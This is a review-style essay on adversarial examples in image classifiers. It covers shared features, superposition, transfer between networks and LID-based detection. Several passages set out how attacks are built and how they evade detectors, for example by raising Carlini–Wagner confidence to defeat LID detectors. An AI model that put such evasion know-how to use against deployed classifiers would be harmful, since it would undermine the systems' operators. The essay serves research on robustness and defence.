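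Sabour and colleagues report that perturbations too small for a person to notice can make an image's internal representation mimic that of another natural image, called the guide. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* adds that when Sabour's team used an inversion technique to turn the altered activations back into pictures, the pictures resembled the guide.

The large number of pixels in an image helps explain why an attack can match a hidden layer's activations, just as it helps explain Fort's multi-attacks. Matching a layer of 4,096 activations requires meeting 4,096 conditions, far fewer than the 99,900 for a multi-attack on 100 images.

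This result bears on the claim that adversarial examples fall into a few minima, because the attacker can use a different guide image every time. Two adversarial images that imitate different photographs of dogs should have internal representations about as similar as those of the two photographs. Adversarial inputs can therefore reach many places within a class's region, and if ordinary attacks reach only a few of them, the cause must be the attack's objective or how it searches.

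Pushing an input into a chosen class takes an only moderately larger change than pushing it into any wrong class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports that, on one dataset, the average squared change was 3.8 times as large for a chosen class at a resolution of 64 pixels, and 2.25 times as large at 400. The perturbations were therefore about 2 and 1.5 times as long.

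### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Adversarial inputs could also have something in common without landing in the same place. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point. If points fill an m-dimensional space evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as rᵐ, so one can estimate m from how the distances to the nearest neighbours increase. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, give the usual estimate:

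LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ(x) / rₖ(x) ) ]⁻¹

Here rᵢ(x) is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, and the sum covers the k nearest. If the three nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.4, 0.7 and 1, the estimate is 2.4. If they are at 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the estimate is 9.1, because most neighbours in a high-dimensional space are almost equally far away.

Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to characterise adversarial inputs. A detector trained on LID values from each hidden layer could distinguish adversarial from normal inputs for five attacks. However, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack only at its lowest confidence setting, κ = 0. The setting κ is the margin by which the wrong class has to win, so at zero the attack can stop as soon as the label changes.

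Lu and colleagues varied κ and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of Carlini–Wagner examples from CIFAR-10 that the detectors caught.

| Confidence κ | Detector trained on the same κ | Detector trained on all five values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.7% |

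Even a detector trained on the same attack it was tested on lost more than half of its detection rate as confidence (κ) rose. The detector trained on all five values of κ had five times as many adversarial examples to learn from, but at κ = 0 it caught half as many as the specialised detector. If LID were a common signature of adversarial inputs, we would expect the mixed training set to help.

A possible explanation is that low-confidence examples lie in the sparse space between classes, while high-confidence ones have moved further into the target class's region and have more ordinary neighbours. But confidence isn't the only factor. With an attack that penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as the squared ones, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.9% at κ = 0 to 60.4% at κ = 10, then fell. LID seems to describe particular attacks at particular settings rather than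 adversarial inputs in general.

Fragility is a more recent candidate for a common property. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) hypothesizes that adversarial inputs lie close to decision boundaries in feature space, so covering part of the image changes their label more easily than a clean image's. In pixel space, an adversarial image must be close to a boundary, because the original image lies within the budget and has the correct label, so the straight line between the two crosses a boundary. In a hidden layer, the distance can be much larger, and it presumably grows with confidence. A detector that relies on fragility should therefore also be tested at several values of κ, since an attacker who knows about it can push the image further past the boundary.

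## Two explanations of shared features: fragile patterns and overlapping representations

Adversarial inputs with the same wrong label have similar activations near the output, but much of that similarity follows from the attack's success. Knowing why such small perturbations work helps us judge whether the inputs have anything more in common. One explanation is that the perturbations alter faint patterns that predict the label in ordinary pictures. Another is that the network stores its features in overlapping directions, so an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing many others. Either could make separate attacks resemble each other.

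### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that image datasets contain many patterns that people can't see but that predict the label well. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, which is broader than a direction in activation space. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

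For a linear feature, f(x) = w·x + c, an attacker who can change each picture by up to ε in L2 norm can lower y·f(x) by ε‖w‖ on every picture. The feature is therefore robust only if the average of y·f(x) was above ε‖w‖ before the attack.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. In a simple case with two independent pixels, the first averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only 0.1 or −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The sign of the second pixel alone gives the right class 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the first. The best classifier weights each pixel by the size of its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical picture of the positive class then scores 1 + 40 · 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second pixel by 0.2 reduces the score to −3 and flips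 the label, and all attacks on this classifier will mostly use that pixel.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training in this model is equivalent to replacing the covariance matrix Σ of each cloud with

Σᵣ = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. If 1/λ is 0.1, the two variances rise from 1 and 0.0025 to about 1.19 and 0.12, and the weights become nearly equal. The same change to the second pixel now lowers a typical score from 0.92 to 0.75, and the label stays.

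### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether real perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a target label t and altered the picture with a targeted attack until an ordinary classifier labelled it t. They stored the altered picture with t as its label, so a person might see a cat labelled "dog". On CIFAR-10, with colour values between 0 and 1, the perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, so a typical value changed by about 2/255. They then trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

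They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns all pictures of one class to the same wrong class. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial pictures, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

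The new network's accuracy of 63% means that perturbations made separately for thousands of pictures contain a common signal, and that ordinary pictures of the target class contain it too. Because the targets were random, the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its new label. If the perturbations towards "dog" had nothing in common, the network could only have memorised them one by one, and its accuracy on new pictures would have been about 10%, which is chance on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy would also have been at chance if the perturbations shared only something that real dogs lack. This result is the best evidence so far that different attacks share features.

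The signal can be a small part of each perturbation. CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training pictures per target. If any two perturbations towards "dog" had a cosine similarity of 0.05, then in the average of 5,000 of them, the part they share would be about 16 times as long as the rest. Training can therefore pick up a signal that is easy to miss when comparing two perturbations.

Gabriel Goh pointed out a possible flaw in the version with random targets. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a small example. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.1. With random labels of 1 and −1, the feature's average product with the label is 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it, so a new network could learn a little about cats from a robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh found a small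 amount of accuracy came from this effect.

The fixed rule removes the problem. If all cats become "dog" and all dogs become "cat", the average product is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, so the robust feature still indicates the wrong class. A network that relied on this feature would get nearly every clean picture wrong. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore more convincing evidence of fragile patterns, even though it is lower than the accuracy with random targets.

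Another objection, from Eric Wallace, was that the new network may just be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it can't be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They add that copying the features is what their own hypothesis describes, since the copied features would be useless on clean pictures unless they really predicted the label. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't establish how many of the old network's features the signal contains.

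Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each training picture x, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same penultimate activations as x. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used a normally trained network to make the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the dataset affects how vulnerable a network becomes, even when the training method stays the same.

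### Adversarial examples without the shared signal

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can avoid these patterns. He attacked a network f but also used ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, with the same architecture and different random starting weights. His attack looks for a perturbation that minimises

L(f, x + δ, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

so that f outputs the target t while the other ten still output the correct label y. If a pattern predicts t in ordinary pictures, the other networks have probably learned it too, and the second term discourages the attacker from using it.

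He then measured how often the attack transferred, meaning that it also fooled a new network that was not used to make it. He also repeated the training experiment with a rule that moves each class to the next one. In the last two columns, "correct" is the new network's accuracy on clean test pictures with their true labels, and "shifted" is its accuracy when the next class counts as the right answer.

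| Attack | Fools f | Transfers | Correct | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fooled f almost as often as PGD, but its perturbations contained very little that helps classify real pictures. Networks trained on the perturbed pictures learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, so their accuracy on the correct labels was below chance. So only some of the successful perturbations within the budget around a picture contain the shared signal, but an attack that only follows the gradient of f tends to find those.

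These perturbations could still share a pattern peculiar to f. The new network might have learned it during training, but a test on clean pictures can't detect this, because clean pictures don't contain the pattern. One could check by giving the new network test pictures perturbed towards random targets and seeing whether its answers match the target or the visible content.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values of −1 or 1 before noise is added, and 10% of the pictures have wrong labels. A simple linear classifier withstands any L∞ perturbation up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test picture. After one pass through the data, before it had fitted the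 wrong labels, the network was still robust. Overfitting caused the vulnerability here, and attacks that exploit it need not share anything with real pictures of the target class.

He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, another function agrees with it on all natural pictures but differs on pictures very close to them. Under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, that function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has such features and their existence reveals little. The experiment with wrong labels doesn't depend on the definition, which is a good reason to give it more weight than the theory.

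Engstrom and colleagues accept the counterexamples. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing a model's mistakes won't get rid of all adversarial examples. They also note that the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network could learn nothing, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared predictive patterns. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks trained under the fixed rule follow the fragile patterns more than the visible content, but when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with PGD, this was true only under the L2 norm (33.2% against 27.3%) and not under L∞ (23.7% against 40.4%).

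### How overlapping directions help an attacker

In superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. If the activations are again a weighted sum of features, h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and each direction vᵢ has length 1, reading off feature j by taking the dot product with vⱼ gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is the interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs, most of the aᵢ are zero, so the sum is small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that the terms add instead of canceling.

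Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work out the best attack for a network with two linear steps. An encoder W first computes h = Wx, and the score of each class c is then w_c·h. The attacker wants to raise the score of the target class relative to that of the source class, the one the input belongs to. A perturbation δ changes h by Wδ, so it changes this margin by

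(w_target − w_source)·Wδ = δ·Wᵀ(w_target − w_source).

This is a dot product between δ and a fixed vector, as in the case of a constant gradient. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation therefore points along that vector:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_target − w_source)

and the margin rises by ε times the vector's length.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents four classes with one input each, and each class has the same direction in the encoder as in the scores. The directions are v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (−1, 0) and v₄ = (0, −1). To attack class 1 towards class 2, the attacker needs v₂ − v₁ = (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so δ ∝ (−1, 1, 1, −1). This vector has length 2, so the margin rises by 2ε. If the layer had four dimensions and the four directions were orthogonal, δ would be proportional to (−1, 1, 0, 0) and the margin would rise by 1.41ε. The gain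 is larger in two dimensions because the overlap lets the attacker also use the inputs for classes 3 and 4.

An attacker can fool the two-dimensional network without changing the correct answer, but can't do this to the network with four orthogonal directions. Suppose the correct class is the one with the largest input, and x starts at (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). In two dimensions, a perturbation of length 0.3 changes x to (0.65, 0.35, 0.35, 0.05), where the network gives classes 1 and 2 the same score. A slightly longer perturbation makes the network choose class 2, although the first input is still nearly twice as large as any other. With four orthogonal directions, the scores become equal only at (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2), where the inputs for classes 1 and 2 are also equal.

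Overlap also gives some attacks on different classes the same best perturbation. Moving class 4 towards class 3 requires v₃ − v₄ = (−1, 1), the same perturbation as moving class 1 towards class 2. In this example, the 12 possible pairs of source and target class therefore have only eight different best directions, all in one plane. With four orthogonal feature directions, all 12 would be different.

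### One perturbation with a useful and a useless part

Both explanations apply to the same example. The perturbation (−1, 1, 1, −1) is the sum of (−1, 1, 0, 0), which changes the real evidence for classes 1 and 2, and (0, 0, 1, −1), which works only through interference. Each part contributes half the gain.

The best attacks for moving inputs from the three other classes to class 2 average about (0, 0.57, 0, −0.57)·ε. A new network trained on such inputs, labelled "2", could learn that the second input counts in favour of class 2, which is also true of clean inputs. Attacks that exploit interference can therefore pass the test of Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* explains their result similarly, as the effect of useful computations that interfere with each other.

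An attacker could also use only the second part, (0, 0, 1, −1). The gain is 1.41ε, the inputs for classes 1 and 2 don't change, and the margin between those classes stays the same in a network with orthogonal directions. Nakkiran found similar perturbations in real networks, which fool one network but contain no evidence for the target class. His results and those of Ilyas and colleagues are both compatible with interference, but neither prove that interference is the cause.

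### Experiments in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks of this kind on a task with a known rule. Each class has one or more inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. Most inputs are zero in any given example. Knowing the rule let them count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

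The cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations and the theoretical optimum was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. With a ReLU added to the output, it was still 0.96 and 0.92 in the two larger settings. SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, reached 0.86 and 0.79 in those settings.

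High agreement is expected for a linear network because the formula is the gradient of the margin. In their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues therefore caution that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability, since the formula holds equally well for orthogonal directions.

The experiments that vary the amount of overlap are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. In layers with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with twenty. The researchers also kept one class direction orthogonal to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula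 predicts.

Overlap may also explain when an attack works on a second network. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change their dot products, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbations. But the order of the directions matters. If classes 2 and 3 swap places in the four-class example, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 becomes (−1, 1, 0, 0), and the original attack achieves only 71% of the possible gain.

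Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tend to be active together. When inputs were independent, networks trained from different random weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the order of the directions was almost completely fixed, and 98% transferred. In small networks, the statistics of the data can therefore determine whether attacks on different networks share features.

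An independent replication in 2026 found the same trends. Its attacks matched the theory almost perfectly, with a similarity of 1.00 in all three settings, probably because the replicators let PGD run on after the first change of label. They also added a baseline of random perturbations, which the original lacks. The perturbations that succeeded had an average similarity to the optimum of 0.64 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.21 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. In the smallest network, therefore, much of the agreement comes from success alone. Stevinson and colleagues describe paired classes as taking orthogonal directions, but in the replication, paired classes in a very narrow layer merged into almost the same direction.

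### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

The evidence from real images concerns the last layer, where the class directions can be read directly from the weights. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated two numbers for every class c:

a_c = g_c·δ  and  r_c = w_c·(w_target − w_source)

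Here g_c is the gradient of the score of class c with respect to the pixels, so a_c estimates how much the perturbation changes that score. r_c is the change we would expect from interference in the last layer. The correlation between a_c and r_c was measured over all classes except the source and target, whose values the attack largely determines.

On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 for m = 2 and fell to 0.81, 0.59 and 0.16 as m grew to 3, 5 and 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the number of dimensions rose from 20 to 100. The same trend appeared in ResNet-50 and in MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolution nor attention. In one example, a perturbation that changed the prediction from lorry to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

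Even with the source and target classes left out, the attack's success guarantees some of the correlation. By the chain rule, a_c is w_c·Δh, where Δh is the approximate change in the narrow layer. With m = 2, this two-dimensional change determines all eight remaining values. If the class directions are spread evenly around a circle, the correlation is roughly the cosine of the angle between Δh and w_target − w_source. A successful attack needs this angle to be less than 90°, and if it were otherwise random, the cosine would average about 0.64. The measured correlation of 0.89 is higher, but the baseline for comparison should be something like 0.64, not zero.

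A fall at m = 10 is also expected from the definitions. If the ten class directions were exactly orthogonal, r_c would be zero for all eight remaining classes, so nothing could correlate with it.

Accuracy under attack hardly depended on the width. Between m = 2 and m = 10, the average overlap of the class directions dropped from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while accuracy without an attack rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues use these numbers to argue that the vulnerability isn't a general weakness of small networks, since accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures did improve with width. But we can also infer that removing most of the interference in the last layer left the network about as vulnerable as before, because the narrowest network still classified 20% of its originally correct pictures correctly under attack,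 and the widest 15%.

The small networks establish that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary, and they expect an attack to use whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. In the wider transformers, that weakness probably lay elsewhere, perhaps in interference at earlier layers.

Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also produced the pattern on CIFAR-10 in a network with the usual wide layer. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

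Pretraining made the networks less alike. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged their classes in similar ways, with cats near dogs, for example. Stevinson and colleagues then took a transformer pretrained on about 15 million other images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and its class directions were almost evenly spaced, in an order that differed randomly between runs. The researchers suggest that the shared arrangement comes from the classes that networks confuse, and that it disappears when a network confuses hardly any. If so, interference in the last layer can't explain features shared between very accurate networks.

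### Adversarial training and the number of features

If interference makes networks vulnerable, training them to be robust should reduce the interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests this prediction with networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are sparser. The researchers trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with a single gradient step, using an L2 budget of 10% of the average input length.

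Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped when features shared a dimension in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks that the researchers compared closely, the normally trained one had twice as much interference. But robust networks were often more robust than their number of features would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

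Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* uses sparse autoencoders, trained on four ResNet18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the activations of robust networks might instead vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. The researchers rescaled the activations before the comparison, but that wouldn't remove such a difference.

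Shi and colleagues also point to untested confounds in this measure. They cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who also used autoencoders but estimated the effective number of features from how evenly the activity is spread over them. By that estimate, adversarial training can increase the number of features, depending on how complex the task is relative to the network's size. Two reasonable measures can therefore show changes in opposite directions. The survey concludes that researchers don't yet know how common the mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary.

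### Below the last layer

Almost all of this evidence comes from networks with known features or from class directions in the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt to study intermediate layers, using CLIP. They used autoencoders to represent its 768 activations with 49,152 features, and attacked 10,000 images with perturbations of at most 0.02 in L∞ norm.

They first checked that the autoencoders preserve what makes an attack work. When they replaced the activations at layer 2, 5 or 8 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, CLIP still misclassified 98% or 99% of the attacked pictures. At layer 11, it misclassified 89%. They then compared the active features of each attacked picture with those of its original and of a copy with random noise. They present the results as exploratory.

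Like the counts of active features in ResNet18, that comparison doesn't show whether attacks on different pictures activate the same features. To test this, one would find the features active in each attacked picture but not in its original, and measure how much they overlap between pictures with the same target. Natural pictures with the target label would be the baseline. Additional overlap in features that also occur in those natural pictures would support the fragile-pattern explanation. Additional overlap in features that rarely occur in them, but whose directions overlap with the target's, would point to interference.

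## Whether adversarial examples carry the same features to other models

Many adversarial examples transfer, so a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Transfer depends only on the networks' outputs, so it doesn't show that the attack changes the same features in both. Suppose one network's hidden layer computes two numbers, (a, b), and its output is a. A second network computes them in the opposite order, (b, a), and outputs the second one. The two networks give the same output for every picture, so every adversarial example transfers. But an attack that raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged shifts the hidden activations by (1, 0) in the first network and by (0, 1) in the second, which are orthogonal.

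The two networks in this example encode the same feature, but real networks may not. If one recognises dogs by their fur and another by their ears, a perturbation that alters both fur and ears will fool both. A shared error therefore shows that two networks respond to the same change in the input, but they may do so through different features.

Targeted attacks provide better evidence than untargeted ones because the second network has to make the same mistake rather than any mistake. With 1,000 classes, it would predict the target class by chance about 0.1% of the time.

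Adversarial examples usually transfer better between networks with a common history. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended heavily on how the two detectors were related. For one attack, sharing a backbone (the main part of the network) mattered more than sharing pretraining and training data, while the reverse was true for a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The researchers suggest overlapping representations as one explanation, but did not measure gradients or representations.

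### Transfer of labels and of representations

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) measured the two kinds of transfer separately. Their source networks, which they attacked directly, were ResNet50s trained on ImageNet. One was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They call the networks with small training budgets "slightly robust".

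To measure label transfer, they took 1,000 images from different classes, gave each a random target class, and attacked the source network with an L∞ budget of 16/255. They then counted how often other networks also gave the target label.

To measure representation transfer, they used the method of Sabour's team to perturb each of 990 starting images so that its penultimate-layer activations in the source network imitated those of a target image. They repeated this for 10 target images, then passed each of the 9,900 pairs of perturbed image and target through a second network and calculated the cosine similarity of their penultimate-layer activations. Both vectors come from the second network, so the similarity doesn't depend on whether the two networks arrange their features in the same order.

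The table gives the results for source networks with training budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 0.1 and 1.

| Second network | Label transfer (0 / 0.1 / 1) | Cosine similarity (0 / 0.1 / 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% / 77.2% / 56.1% | 0.46 / 0.59 / 0.54 |
| VGG16 | 40.0% / 78.8% / 62.4% | 0.33 / 0.53 / 0.49 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% / 84.0% / 67.0% | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.68 |
| ViT | 3.9% / 33.4% / 36.0% | 0.07 / 0.20 / 0.20 |
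| CLIP | 0.4% / 11.2% / 26.7% | 0.53 / 0.59 / 0.61 |

Attacks on the ordinary ResNet50 made VGG16 predict the chosen label 40% of the time, but their representations transferred poorly to most networks. Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may share only a few features, which are very vulnerable. Those few could transfer a label without making the representations similar overall. Suppose a layer has 100 equally strong features, each either 1 or −1, and the label changes when four of them take the target's values. If the other 96 are unrelated to the target, the average cosine similarity to the target is only 0.04.

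Springer and colleagues don't report how similar the image pairs were before the attack, so the individual numbers are hard to interpret. Much of CLIP's 0.53 similarity was probably there already, since the label transferred in only 0.4% of cases. For VGG16, the source with a training budget of 5 gave a similarity of 0.33, the same as the ordinary source. If the attack on that very robust source did not push the pairs apart, their original similarity was at most 0.33, and the slightly robust source raised it by at least 0.19. The improvement from slight robustness is therefore better established than the absolute amount of transfer.

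The explanation for ordinary networks also depends on comparing two different attacks. The representation attack is designed to match every penultimate activation, while the label attack only has to raise one class score. We therefore can't use low similarity after the representation attack to infer what the label attack changed. Recording VGG16's activations for the label attacks that succeeded on it would test the explanation directly.

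The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10. Similarity in DenseNet121 was 0.71 with an ordinary source network and 0.74 with the best slightly robust one. It rose more in ViT, from 0.27 to 0.38. The claim that ordinary networks share few features may therefore depend on the dataset.

### Why a slightly robust source helps

Springer and colleagues propose that slightly robust networks learn features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. A network trained with a larger budget stops using many of the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on, so attacks on it no longer alter those features. This would explain why transfer to ordinary networks rises and then falls as the training budget grows.

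Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall without hidden features. They measured how sharply the source network's loss curves around an image, and the cosine similarity between its loss gradients and those of the second network. As the training budget grew, the loss quickly became smoother and then hardly changed, while the gradients steadily became less similar. Based on correlations, they conjecture that the gain in smoothness outweighs the drop in similarity only at small budgets.

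Their results with other training methods suggest that robustness itself isn't essential. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, untargeted attacks fooled a ResNet50 54.3% of the time when made on an ordinary source model and 59.0% when made on an adversarially trained one. Training the source with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the training loss stays low even if they change slightly, raised the rate to 76.1%. Training it with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, lowered the rate to 13.5% at the strongest setting.

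The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients at unaltered images, while Springer and colleagues compared penultimate activations after 300 attack steps. Two networks' gradients could differ more at the start of an attack even though a long attack on one network changes more of the features that both use.

Very robust networks are still useful as sources for attacks on other robust networks. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, attacks made on ordinary networks did not transfer to adversarially trained ones, but attacks succeeded considerably more often as the source network became more robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input remain sensitive to attack in different networks, and found that similarity was near zero if either network had ordinary training and consistently positive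 if both were robust. Plain PGD transferred among the robust networks about as well as an attack designed to transfer.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on adversarially trained models. It attributes this to models relying on the same meaningful image regions, based on attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. But two networks can both depend on a dog's head and still use different features of it, so the maps are stronger evidence of shared locations than of shared representations.

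### Perturbing the input and perturbing the activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compared ordinary attacks with attacks that add a perturbation directly to a hidden layer. Their argument generalises the example of the two swapped numbers. Let φ(x) be a network's vector of H hidden activations and let its output be

f(x) = w·φ(x).

If one network has activations φ(x) and weights w, and a second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, then both give the same output for every x. Any perturbation of the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount.

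If an attacker instead adds δ to the hidden activations, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. These are generally different. Under an L2 budget, the best δ for the first network points along w. The fraction of its effect that carries over to the second network is

R = w·Qw / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, Qw points in a random direction, so R averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√H. Half the time the perturbation pushes the second network's output the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues also prove that

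P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2).

For a layer with 512 activations, the typical R is about 0.04, and the probability that at least a fifth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is at most 1 in 14,000. As H grows, the typical effect shrinks only as 1/√H, but the probability of a large effect falls exponentially.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. ReLU networks also can't differ by an arbitrary rotation, because their activations can't be negative and most rotations would produce negative numbers. They can, however, have the same units in a different order. If the weights in w average about zero, a random reordering gives nearly the same typical R as a random rotation. If all the weights were equal, reordering them would change nothing and the hidden attack would transfer perfectly. So the bound doesn't apply to every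 pair of equivalent networks, though the problem it describes is real.

### The experiment with ten classifiers

To test the argument on image classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and optimised a single perturbation to make the source network assign all of them to a chosen wrong class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, then applied it to networks not used to optimise it.

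Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the source network, or slightly worse. Perturbations of hidden activations worked on the source but mostly failed on the others. A larger perturbation budget made them stronger on the source but didn't improve transfer.

Attacking up to seven networks at once didn't improve transfer either, though seven sources should do better than one if averaging over networks is enough to find a common direction. If the directions that fool the seven networks are perpendicular, one perturbation can combine them all without finding a shared direction. For a given L2 length, this combined perturbation would have 38% of the effect on each network that a perturbation designed for that network alone would have, and no systematic effect on an eighth network.

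Layer 1 was a partial exception, since perturbations there occasionally transferred. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations have diverged less at this depth. Some similarity would not be surprising, because the first layer works directly on the pixels, but Gupta and colleagues didn't measure it for these classifiers.

The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget was about eight times the usual 8/255. A perturbation of that size could contain clearly visible parts of the target class. Pixel attacks with a smaller budget might transfer less well.

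Gupta and colleagues found that perturbations to hidden activations transferred better between models whose activations already matched. Thirteen versions of one language model, fine-tuned from the same weights, had average cosine similarities above 0.9, and perturbations transferred between them. Independently developed models had similarities below 0.05, though some pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99. CKA ignores rotations, so it can be high even when a direction in one model has no effect in the other.

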